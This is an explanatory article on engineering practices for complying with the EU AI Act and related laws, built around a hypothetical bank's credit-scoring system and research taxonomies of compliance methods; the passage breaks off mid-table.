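# Engineering practices for complying with AI regulation in software development

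## What AI law asks of a software team

Software teams use engineering practices for AI compliance to make an AI system conform to the law and to show that it does. Teams need these practices because AI laws mostly prescribe results. For example, the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024) requires the maker of a credit-scoring system to examine its training data for bias, but leaves the maker to work out how to measure bias and how much is too much. Researchers, standards bodies and companies have proposed methods for meeting such requirements, many of them first developed for privacy, medical-device and aviation rules.

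A regulation, in the general sense, is a binding rule that a public authority can enforce. EU lawyers also use the word for a law that applies directly in every member state, and the AI Act is a regulation in both senses. A standard is a technical document that experts agree on in a standards body, and following it is normally voluntary. Regulatory compliance means following binding public rules and being able to show this to someone else, such as an auditor or a market surveillance authority (the public body that polices products on the market). To do so, a company needs evidence, meaning records that let an outsider check the claim. For example, a bank may be right that its system treats men and women alike, but it can't show this to an auditor if it kept no test results.

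### A bank and its credit-scoring system

A hypothetical European bank wants to build an ordinary kind of system that scores people who apply for consumer loans. Its own developers and data scientists train a model on records of past loans to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay. A loan officer sees the score and decides whether to approve the loan. Work starts in late 2026, and the bank plans to put the system into use in early 2028.

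The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices, sets disclosure rules for some systems such as chatbots, and leaves most other systems alone. The most extensive engineering duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives the example of credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, which is covered by point 5(b) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses.

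The same requirements have to fit a loan model, a CV-sorting tool and the software in a surgical robot, and they have to outlast several generations of technology. That is a good reason to write them as outcomes, but it leaves them without numerical limits. Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and gives no figure or metric. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) had to choose their own limits when they wrote automatic checks for a credit-scoring model trained on a public data set of 1,000 applicants. They required at least 70% accuracy. The ratio between men's and women's outcome rates had to exceed 0.80, a threshold taken from a US rule of thumb for hiring, while the threshold for the equivalent ratio between age groups was only 0.50. Another team could justify different limits, and a supervisory authority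 could reject either set.

### Providers and deployers

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. Most of the engineering work falls to the provider. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs. Deployers that use these systems for credit scoring must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use.

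The bank is both provider and deployer, since it builds the system and its own loan officers use it. If it licensed the system to a second bank, that bank would be only a deployer, unless it put its own name on the system or substantially modified it, which would make it the provider. Under the Act as amended in 2026, the first bank would then have to give the second technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. If the bank buys a model or a data service for its system, it and the supplier must agree in writing what information and technical access the bank will get, although free and open-source suppliers are largely exempt.

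### The duties, article by article

Ten articles of the Act account for most of what a development team has to do for a high-risk system.

| Article | What the provider must do | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing so throughout the system's life | Wrongly refusing reliable applicants from one group |
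| 10, data | Train and test on relevant, representative data, and examine the data for bias | Loan records with few young applicants |
| 11, documentation | Write technical documentation before release and keep it current | A file on the model, its data and its tests |
| 12, logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Time, model version and score for each application |
| 13, information for deployers | Supply instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | Guidance for loan officers on reading a score |
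| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | A way for an officer to set a score aside |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and hold it | Error rates that stay stable when incomes shift |
| 17, quality management | Run the work under written policies, procedures and responsibilities | A named person who approves each model version |
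| 43, conformity assessment | Show before release that the system meets the requirements | A check that the bank carries out itself |
| 72, monitoring after release | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Comparing predicted defaults with real ones |

Articles 9 to 15 concern the system, and Article 17 concerns the organisation that makes it. These requirements also depend on one another. The monitoring plan under Article 72 is part of the technical documentation under Article 11, so before anyone uses the system, the bank has to decide how it will monitor it in use. The documentation also has to demonstrate compliance with all of Articles 9 to 15, so a team that threw away its bias test results would have to run the tests again.

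The duties in two rows are lighter for a bank than for most companies. Under Article 17(4), a financial institution that complies with banking rules on internal governance meets most of the quality management system requirements, except those on risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. Among the stand-alone uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently involve an outside assessor, so no certifier inspects the bank's work before release. A provider that breaches its duties still risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

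### The timetable since July 2026

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as the bank's, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What applies from then |
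|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, governance, and most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the transparency duties of Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) |
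| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) |

Much of the research literature still gives the AI Act's original deadlines. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, for instance, describe the Act's obligations as binding from August 2026. For credit scoring, they apply from 2 December 2027; the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current wording of the Act with every change marked.

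The amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 9 to 15 and 17. Articles 43 and 72 are outside those sections, so they kept the general date of 2 August 2026. This should matter little in practice, because the rules that make a system high-risk are in Section 1, and until those apply there is no high-risk system to assess or monitor.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot or a similar system, and deployers to disclose deepfakes. Providers of generative systems must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Those with systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this duty. Article 50 does not cover a credit score that only loan officers see, but it would cover a chatbot that the bank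 added to explain refusals to applicants.

High-risk systems lawfully released before the new date are subject to the high-risk duties only once their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that rushed to release its system in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties as long as it did not significantly change the design, which is hard when the model has to be updated as the economy changes. The bank in the example releases its system in 2028, so it has to comply from the first day.

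### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The European Union postponed the duties largely because the technical standards were late. EU product law relies on standards to turn much of what it requires into something an engineer can build and test. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard in support of a law. Once the Commission cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Whoever follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A provider can meet the law without following the standard, but it then has to show for itself that the product complies.

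For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. The first standard they published was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. Publication alone does not give providers a presumption of conformity. They gained it on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision citing the standard appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. Papers that refer to "prEN 18286" mean the earlier draft, and their remark that no provider can yet claim the presumption is out of date for quality management.

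The remaining standards were still in development on 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament last updated its timeline. A provider can therefore follow a cited standard for Article 17 but has none for the seven articles on the system itself. This is close to the worst order for the bank, because its compliance with banking rules already covers most of Article 17.

Other standards can help, though they give no presumption of conformity. The main one is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues call certification to it the strongest available sign of due diligence, but they note that it covers how an organisation governs its AI and doesn't produce the technical evidence that Articles 9 to 15 require.

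### Similar demands in other laws

Little of this work is unique to the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has required data protection by design, records of processing and impact assessments for risky uses since 2018. Makers of medical devices in the EU have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, run a quality management system, pass a conformity assessment and monitor their products after sale. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI, including loan screening, to plan for risks, explain results, provide for human supervision and keep documents showing they have done so. EU law lets a deployer reuse parts of its GDPR impact assessment in the assessment of fundamental rights, and lets a device maker add the AI Act's quality management requirements to its existing system. Experience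 with the older laws is therefore evidence about AI compliance, at least where the task is the same. The overlap can also add work. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues point out that a bank with a credit-scoring system must also comply with the GDPR and with EU laws on digital resilience and network security, and that one incident can trigger four reporting duties, each with its own authority, form and deadline.

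### Six phases of development

Software engineers commonly divide a project into phases, which makes it easier to see where each legal duty belongs. In the requirements phase, the bank's team settles what the scoring system must do and which rules apply. In design, it chooses the system's structure, including which data go in, what the loan officer sees and where the logs are kept. In development, it writes the code and, because this is an AI system, also prepares the data and trains the model. In quality assurance, it tests the result against the requirements. Deployment covers final approval and release, and maintenance covers everything after that, from monitoring and repairs to retraining.

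In practice, teams repeat these phases many times, and machine learning shortens the cycle because a disappointing test often sends them back to the data. When the bank retrains its model on newer loans in 2029, the system is in maintenance, but the team is again choosing data, training and testing. The team then has to decide whether the retrained model is still the system it assessed before release.

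## The kinds of compliance practice and where each is used

A compliance practice is any means that a team uses to conform to the law or to show that it does. Examples include a procedure for reading the GDPR, a program that scans code and a diagram of who may see which data. *Systematic Mapping Study on Requirements Engineering for Regulatory Compliance of Software Systems* (Kosenkov, Elahidoost et al., 2024) sorts the practices from seven years of research into six types. A mapping study counts and sorts the research on a topic without judging whether its results are right. Requirements engineering is the work of finding out, writing down and checking what a system must do.

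The researchers searched four academic databases for peer-reviewed work published from 2017, the year after the EU adopted the GDPR, to the end of 2023. Every record had to mention software, requirements and at least one word such as "regulation", "compliance" or "certification". The search returned 6,914 records, or 5,712 without duplicates. Two of the researchers screened these, mostly by title and abstract, and kept 280 studies. Some of these only describe problems, and the rest propose 249 practices in total.

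### Six types of practice

| Type | Practices | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology | 173 | A way of working: guidelines, e-learning programmes, methods, processes and general approaches | GuideMe, six steps from GDPR duties to privacy controls |
| Tool | 28 | A program that helps people develop, test or analyse software, its data or its documentation | HPDROID, which examines an app's privacy policy and its code |
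| Descriptive model | 23 | A structured description of a system or of rules, often in a formal notation; includes vocabularies and taxonomies | APDL, a common language in which privacy experts and developers can state requirements |
| Pattern | 15 | A reusable piece of design, with its benefits and the context it suits | Ways to help users understand how a system uses their personal data |
| Requirements | 9 | Statements that a certain kind of system should have a certain property | Generic requirements for networks of connected devices |
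| Metrics | 1 | A mathematical way to measure some aspect of a system or method | Measures for judging whether agile methods or DevOps suit regulated communications software |

More than two thirds of the practices are methodologies, so this research mostly gives teams instructions for work they must do themselves. GuideMe, for example, takes a developer through six steps that link each data-protection duty to the privacy controls that fulfil it. HPDROID does more of the work by extracting how an app handles personal data, both as described in its privacy policy and as implemented in its code, so a developer can see where the two differ.

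Only one entry falls under metrics, which looks odd given how much AI law depends on measurement. The search probably explains part of this. Machine-learning researchers have proposed many measures of accuracy and fairness, but this search would miss a paper on a fairness measure if it didn't mention regulation or software requirements.

### Where the types come from

Kosenkov and colleagues adapted their list from *Artifact Types in Information Systems Design Science* (Offermann, Blom and colleagues, 2010). Design science is the branch of information systems research that produces designs, such as methods or systems, rather than explaining how people use existing ones. Offermann and colleagues read 106 papers and found 62 that seemed to offer a design practitioners could use. They sorted these designs into eight types: system designs, methods, languages and notations, algorithms, guidelines,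 requirements, patterns and metrics.

Kosenkov and colleagues kept requirements, patterns and metrics almost unchanged. They merged guidelines and methods into "methodology", and defined a model by combining the older definitions of a system design and a notation. They dropped algorithms and added tools.

Two of these changes reverse deliberate decisions by Offermann and colleagues. They had rejected "model" as too generic a label, and they had no type for working software because they saw it as a way to test a more general design. Bringing tools back makes sense for compliance, since a bank wants software it can run. It is less helpful to bring back "model", which is still vague. People on an AI project will take it to mean the trained model, so "descriptive model" is the safer name.

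The boundaries between the types were unclear from the start. When three researchers on Offermann's team each sorted the 62 papers with the finished list, all three agreed on only 31. A short discussion settled 12 more. The other 19 needed a closer reading, and five of those turned out to contain no design. Kosenkov and colleagues report almost perfect agreement on which studies to include, but they give no such figure for sorting the practices into types, so their counts of 15 patterns and 23 descriptive models are best read as approximate.

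### Guidelines, methods, processes and principles

For a team choosing a practice, it's more useful to separate guidelines, methods and processes than to call them all methodologies, as Kosenkov and colleagues would. The bank, for instance, has to examine its loan records for bias. A guideline might recommend comparing young applicants with older ones without specifying how. A method would specify how to group the applicants in those records and which rates to calculate, and would produce a list of differences that someone has to explain. A process would have the data team do this before every retraining and a named manager approve the result. With only the guideline, the bank would have to work out the grouping, the rates, the schedule and the approval itself.

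Kosenkov and colleagues refer to "principles and practices" throughout, but none of their six types is for principles. A principle is a general aim that guides decisions without specifying what to do. For example, data protection by design means the bank should think about privacy from the start, but it doesn't specify what to build. *A Process for Reviewing Design Science Research Papers to Enhance Content Knowledge* (Osei-Bryson, 2024) includes design principles as a separate type in a list collected from earlier researchers.

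By contrast, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) excluded papers that discuss only high-level principles from their *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, arguing that principles without further guidance leave practitioners with "nothing much beyond truisms". They are largely right about compliance work, because an auditor can check whether a team followed a method but has little to check in a principle. Principles still deserve a separate class because a law can make one binding, as the GDPR does with data protection by design. A team then needs other kinds of practices to comply with it.

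### Practices that fit more than one type

Some practices are hard to place even with these finer distinctions. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, may not be a practice at all. Kosenkov and colleagues treat standards as a type of regulation because regulators can refer to or enforce them. On that view, the bank complies with ISO/IEC 42001, and a practice is whatever helps it do so. But no law obliges the bank to follow this standard. The bank would adopt it as a ready-made way to organise responsibilities and approvals, which makes the standard a process.

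The same question arises for standards in other industries, where the answer can differ. Among the 260 studies that name a regulation, 34 deal with DO-178C and its companion standards for aircraft software, and 14 deal with ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. *Compliance checking of software processes* (Castellanos Ardila, Gallina and Ul Muram, 2022) describes such standards as effectively rules, because companies need certification against them. A sensible test is to count a document as a regulation for a team if a public authority can enforce it against that team, and as a practice otherwise. By this test, even a harmonised standard under the AI Act is a practice, because a provider may choose another way to comply.

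A model card is a short document that describes what a trained model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. The completed card fits the definition of a descriptive model because it is a structured description of a system. This label works best because it also covers the blank template. Offermann and colleagues had a separate type for notations, meaning systems for making statements about part of reality, and Kosenkov and colleagues included notations in their category of models. One could also call the template a pattern because teams reuse it, and that label would fit better if someone wrote up when to use the template and its drawbacks. Lu and colleagues, who write up patterns this way, mention documentation templates only as one of several ad hoc aids that came before their catalogue. A bank policy that every model must have a card is a requirement.

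The mapping study also seems to misclassify one of its own examples, an "architectural viewpoint" based on a legal analysis of the GDPR, as a pattern. The viewpoint gives software architects concepts for describing a system, whatever its design, from the standpoint of data protection. It doesn't provide a reusable piece of design, as a pattern would, so it belongs with the descriptive models.

### Governance, process and product

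Lu and colleagues, at the Australian science agency CSIRO, sorted practices by where they take effect. Governance patterns set rules and responsibilities for an industry, an organisation or a team. Process patterns shape how a team develops a system, and product patterns are features of the system itself. The researchers reviewed 205 academic items and 69 items of "grey literature", such as company and government publications, found in searches up to July 2022. Every entry in their full catalogue gives the context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses.

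This arrangement helps a company decide who is responsible for each practice. Industry-level governance is for regulators and similar bodies, organisation-level for management, and team-level for developers. The catalogue also separates the people who use an AI system, such as a loan officer, from the people it affects, such as a loan applicant.

The catalogue uses the word "pattern" very broadly. Its industry-level governance patterns include regulation itself and the regulatory sandbox, in which an authority lets companies try out new products on a small scale under relaxed rules. A bank can't adopt a regulation as a practice, and it can use a sandbox only where an authority runs one. Many of the governance and process patterns would count as methodologies in the mapping study, which is one reason that study found so few patterns.

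Some solutions fit several levels. A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. Lu and colleagues classify it as organisation-level governance and link it to a product pattern, a registry that stores such lists. This overlap is useful because management decides that every system must have a list, and developers build the registry.

Castellanos Ardila and colleagues distinguish three times to check whether a development process follows the rules. An auditor can inspect the work afterwards, software can check the team's steps during the work, or the company can build the rules into the process when designing it. Checking afterwards is the traditional approach, but it is risky because a team may have designed its process without knowing which rules applied. If the bank discovers in 2028 that nobody recorded why the team excluded certain loan records, it may be unable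 to reconstruct the reasons.

### How much of the work software does

Of the 280 studies, 74 automate some part of compliance. At least 46 of these don't propose a tool as defined in the six types, so automation is also common in methodologies and other practices. Kosenkov and colleagues described the extent of automation using four stages from the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In the bank's bias check, software might collect the loan decisions, calculate approval rates by age group, determine that a difference is too large, and block the model's release.

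| Stages automated | Studies |
|---|---|
| Analysis only | 33 |
| Acquisition and analysis | 19 |
| Analysis and decision | 9 |
| Acquisition only | 5 |
| Decision only | 3 |
| Acquisition, analysis and decision | 2 |
| All four stages | 3 |

Analysis appears in 66 of the 74 studies, decisions in 17 and action in three. So up to 2023, researchers mostly built software that informs a person, who then decides. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, found a similar preference among practitioners. They interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 people about using language models to check requirements against the AI Act. Participants thought these tools were promising for matching duties to requirements and for organising evidence, but had strong concerns about full automation. Both samples are small, and the researchers recruited the interviewees through their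 own network.

### The difficulties that practices address

A team could also look for a practice by starting from the difficulty it faces. Kosenkov and colleagues found at least one compliance difficulty in 255 of the 280 studies and grouped the difficulties into 14 categories. A study can appear in several categories.

| Difficulty | Studies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract regulations | 96 | Developers can't use the legal text directly as software requirements |
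| Conflict with existing practices | 84 | Agile teams lack the documentation that auditors expect |
| Need for specialist knowledge | 72 | Engineers don't know the law, and lawyers don't know the technology |
| Missing or inadequate practices | 71 | No available practice covers the whole life of a system |
| Complexity | 69 | Laws contain many conditions and exceptions, and systems are large |
| Interaction between experts | 58 | Lawyers and engineers work apart and use different terms |
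| Cost | 58 | Small companies struggle to pay for expertise and audits |
| Proving compliance | 55 | Evidence is incomplete, or too extensive for a regulator to follow |
| Enforcement | 52 | Developers ignore a rule or treat it as box-ticking |
| Changing context | 37 | A law or its interpretation changes |
| Several regulations at once | 35 | Rules overlap or contradict each other |
| Changing software | 33 | An update or retraining puts compliance in doubt |
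| Organisational problems | 29 | Nobody knows who is responsible |
| Gaps in regulation | 26 | No rule yet covers a new technology |

Many of the studies accept that lawmakers write in general terms on purpose. Kosenkov and colleagues were more surprised to find studies reporting that engineers in the older fields of safety and quality also find their rules too abstract, since those rules usually take the form of technical standards. The AI Act standards still in development will probably reduce the need for interpretation, but they may not remove it.

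Sorting the practices by the difficulties they address has a serious drawback, because half of the practices address more than one. Kosenkov and colleagues counted 624 pairings of a practice with a difficulty, or about two and a half per practice. Many of these pairings are loose, because researchers often list several difficulties to explain why their work matters without stating which ones their practice is supposed to solve.

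The pairings show where researchers have put their effort. Abstract regulations account for 82 of the 624 pairings, and descriptive models address this difficulty more often than any other. Organisational problems account for 21 and gaps in regulation for 15. The low figure for gaps is understandable, since a development team can't write the missing law. The low figure for organisational problems is more worrying, because a method for finding bias won't help a bank if nobody there has the job of using it.

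### How far to trust the findings

Most of these practices have had little testing. Kosenkov and colleagues scored each study 0 or 1 on seven criteria for scientific rigour and industrial relevance. Only 40 of the 280 studies earned a point for scale, which suggests that most researchers tried their ideas on toy examples. On validity, 207 scored zero, and many of these didn't discuss why their results might be wrong. A zero doesn't mean that a practice fails, and some of the studies propose no testable practice. Still, a team that picks a practice from this literature will probably be among the first to use it on a real product.

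Lawyers are also scarce in this research. Only 38 studies considered involving both software engineers and legal experts in developing, applying or validating a practice, and that count includes studies that only planned to involve them in future work. A practice that no lawyer has checked may rest on a misreading of the law that good engineering won't reveal.

Castellanos Ardila and colleagues found much the same in the narrower field of automatic compliance checking. They selected 41 studies from 2,034 search results, and most of the solutions were concepts or early prototypes that still needed people to prepare the input. Even GuideMe, one of the better-defined methods, is weak at tracing requirements back to the legal text, which matters to auditors. Lai and colleagues report that its developers acknowledge this weakness.

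The findings also need care when applied to AI, because few of the studies concern it. Of the 268 studies that Kosenkov and colleagues could assign to a field of regulation, 101 concern privacy and only 21 concern AI. The GDPR features in 79 studies, while eight consider the AI Act or the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019. Financial software accounts for 14 of the 232 studies with a clear area of application. The search also ended seven months before the AI Act entered into force. Gaps in regulation were the top difficulty in the AI studies, but the Act has since filled many of these gaps in the EU.

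The study's discussion of reading a law and tracing its provisions should apply well to AI, since the task is much the same for any regulation. It is less useful for handling training data or models that change after release.

No newer mapping appears to have replaced it. Lai and colleagues still relied on it in July 2026 and singled out its findings on weak validation and low industrial involvement. *A Rapid Review Regarding the Concept of Legal Requirements in Requirements Engineering* (2025) has a narrower subject, as its title indicates. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (2026) reviews 45 more recent studies, but it classifies the challenges companies face rather than their practices.

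*Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) has the most useful recent list of practices aimed at the AI Act itself. It includes a card for documenting a system's intended purpose, an extended quality model for safety-critical AI, language-model tools that help draft technical documentation, and a governance framework that a financial organisation introduced. These practices fit the existing types fairly easily, so the classification is less outdated than the counts.

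### Practices across the phases of development

Kosenkov and colleagues could link 254 studies to one or more phases of development. Of these, 74 cover only requirements engineering, 51 the whole lifecycle, 20 only quality assurance, 17 only design, 16 only development and two only maintenance. Another 58 combine requirements engineering with a later phase, most often quality assurance or design. The published breakdown lists no study on deployment alone.

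Requirements engineering leads partly because the search admitted only records that contained the word "requirement". The search could easily have missed a study of automatic checks before release, for example. The 51 studies of the whole lifecycle also cover it less fully than their scope suggests. Many of them fit compliance into a development method such as agile, and none sets out what each phase has to contribute.

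The shortage of work on maintenance is harder to explain. Dozens of studies name changes in the law or in the software as a difficulty, yet only two concentrate on the phase in which most of those changes occur. *Classifier or Prompt* (2025), a study of software that links requirements to legal provisions, describes two situations engineers face. A team may start from the law while it is still deciding what to build, or a new law may arrive when the system is already in use. In the second case, engineers have to work out which provisions apply and trace the existing requirements to them. The bank will have to do this whenever the rules change after 2028.

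The table below sorts practices by kind and phase, and splits methodology into guidelines, methods and processes. Most of the examples come from the mapping study and the 2026 list of AI Act practices. Federated learning, which trains a shared model while the data stay with their owners, and the component registry come from Lu and colleagues. The release approval, the model card and two of the metrics come from the bank's case. Principles have no row because they apply in every phase. A dash means only that none of the works discussed here gives a clear example.

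| Kind | Requirements | Design | Development | Quality assurance | Deployment | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | – | – | Advice on fairness for agile AI teams | Summary of recommended verification methods | – | – |
| Method | GuideMe | Privacy threat modelling | – | Translating AI Act duties into quality characteristics and assessment steps | – | – |
| Process | – | – | Agile process extended to meet a security standard | – | Approval of each model version by a named manager | Surveillance of medical software after sale |
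| Pattern | – | Ways to show users how a system uses their data | Federated learning | – | Registry of each release's components | – |
| Descriptive model | Card stating a system's intended purpose | Architectural viewpoint for data protection | – | Quality model extended for the AI Act | Model card supplied with the system | – |
| Requirements | – | Generic requirements for connected devices | – | List of safeguards for evaluating open-source applications | – | – |
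| Metric | – | – | Measures of how well DevOps suits regulated work | Ratio between men's and women's outcome rates | – | Gap between predicted and real defaults |
| Tool | GaiusT, which annotates legal documents | – | Language model that helps draft documentation | HPDROID | – | Software that traces existing requirements to a new law |

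## Finding out which rules apply

A development team has to know which rules apply before it can choose practices for following them. The most detailed official help with the AI Act is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the bank may have to revisit some of its answers.

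### Describing the intended purpose

Classification depends mostly on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The Act defines this purpose by the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation together. If the bank's manual limits the system to consumer loans but its website offers scores to landlords, checking tenants is probably part of the purpose too.

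Hupont and colleagues designed use-case cards to record a system's purpose. The cards build on the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation that software engineers already use to describe who uses a system and for what. *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language* (2022) applies the idea to software that deals with human emotions. It renames four fields of the usual UML form and adds one for application areas.

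| Field | Usual UML name | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Scope | Estimate how likely a person is to repay a consumer loan, to support a loan officer's decision |
| User | Primary actor | The bank's loan officers |
| Target persons | Stakeholders and interests | People who apply for a consumer loan |
| Misuses | Open issues | Using the score to choose tenants or job applicants |
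| Application areas | None | Consumer credit (Annex III, point 5(b)) |

The form leaves out algorithms and architecture, which rarely affect classification. Its weakness is that it records only what the development team believes, so whoever approves the sales material needs a copy.

### AI systems and banned practices

The Act covers only AI systems, and an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The bank's model qualifies because it learned from past loans how to turn an application into an estimate. A scorecard with points set by hand would probably not qualify, because Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

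The nine banned practices come next, and social scoring is the closest to the bank's work. The ban covers scoring people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour. Ordinary credit scoring is allowed because income and repayment history are directly relevant to a loan. A team would have to check the ban again before adding data about applicants' friends or social media posts.

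### The two routes to high-risk status

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product route applies when the system is a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The other route is Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas. The list is exhaustive, so being used in one of those areas doesn't by itself make a system high-risk.

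Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems intended either to evaluate a person's creditworthiness or to establish a credit score, which can be a number, a ranking or a label. The bank's system is therefore on the list, even though a loan officer makes the final decision. As the European Commission points out, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose.

The Commission does not classify related systems as high-risk if they assess only companies, value collateral, or monitor existing loans for the bank's internal risk management. A separate system that only sets interest rates is also not high-risk, but one that assesses applicants and sets their rates in a single process is.

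The Commission also leaves out premium credit cards and "special loans, such as leisure/travel loans", because it doesn't consider them essential services. Relying on this exclusion would be risky for a bank. Annex III mentions essential services in the heading of point 5, but point 5(b) refers to creditworthiness without that limit, so a court could read it more widely. A provider would also have to prove that its system served only the excluded products. The bank's system scores all kinds of consumer loans, so it is high-risk on either reading.

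### The Article 6(3) exception

A system on the list can still avoid high-risk status if it doesn't materially influence decisions. Under Article 6(3), the provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The lending examples below apply the Commission's explanations.

| Condition | What could qualify | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing payslips and bank statements in fixed folders | Marking documents as more or less useful |
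| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in an officer's written decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Showing a reviewer how a finished decision differs from similar ones | Suggesting an outcome for a live application |
| Preparatory task | Finding the lending rules that apply to a case | Recommending whether to approve it |

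The exception doesn't apply to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's economic situation or reliability. A credit score does this, so the bank can't use the exception. This limit can also apply to systems that look harmless. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions but also evaluates the recruiters' own characteristics. A tool that rated loan officers in the same way wouldn't qualify for the exception either.

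Splitting a system into small modules doesn't avoid the rule either, because the Commission treats modules as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision. Software that only files payslips could qualify for the exception, but if it also extracted each applicant's income and passed it to the scoring model, it would probably count as part of the high-risk system.

Before release, a provider that relies on the exception must document the system's intended purpose, why the system is on the list, which condition it meets and why it does no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported that the 2026 compromise on amending the Act restored this registration duty. Authorities can re-examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified its system to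 avoid the high-risk duties.

### A fraud-detection system

Suppose the bank also builds a system to spot forged payslips. Point 5(b) exempts systems used to detect financial fraud, and the European Commission applies this exemption if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. The system then falls outside point 5(b) even if its output feeds into the credit assessment.

This is hard to reconcile with how the Commission treats other systems that serve two purposes. A system that both scores applicants and calculates how much capital the bank must hold is high-risk, whichever purpose is the main one. A system that only flags forged documents is safely within the fraud exception. A "risk score" that mixes signs of forgery with signs of financial trouble is much harder to defend under that exception, because financial trouble is about the ability to repay. The team would do better to keep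 the two outputs separate.

The fraud exception doesn't cover anti-money-laundering systems, but they normally fall outside point 5(b) anyway. They become high-risk if the bank links them to credit scoring and intends them for both purposes.

### Adapting a general-purpose model

Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a system it did not build. This happens if it rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk. The last case is easy to miss with general-purpose AI.

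Suppose the bank licenses an office assistant based on a large language model. The credit department writes a standard prompt that asks the assistant to read an application and rate the applicant's ability to repay. If the supplier sold the assistant for writing and search and consistently ruled out credit scoring, the bank has changed the assistant's purpose and is now the provider of a high-risk system, even though its staff didn't train a model or write any code.

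The answer may be different if the supplier advertised the assistant for lending, or for almost any use. The European Commission would then count high-risk uses as part of the supplier's intended purpose, even if the terms of service excluded them. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, comments that this may be a hard standard to meet, since many suppliers of general-purpose AI advertise uses such as recruitment. If high-risk uses are part of the intended purpose, the supplier is already the provider of a high-risk system, and the bank may be only a deployer. The bank should therefore keep dated copies of the supplier's sales material with the contract.

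The bank's role is clearer if its developers build their own scoring application around a model they access over the internet. The bank has then developed an AI system and is its provider from the start, rather than becoming one under Article 25. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article.

### Handling several laws at once

Other laws continue to apply to a high-risk system, and each asks something different about the same score.

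| Law | Question about the score | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Is the system intended to score people for credit? | The high-risk duties apply |
| GDPR | Does the score in effect decide the application? | The limits on solely automated decisions apply |
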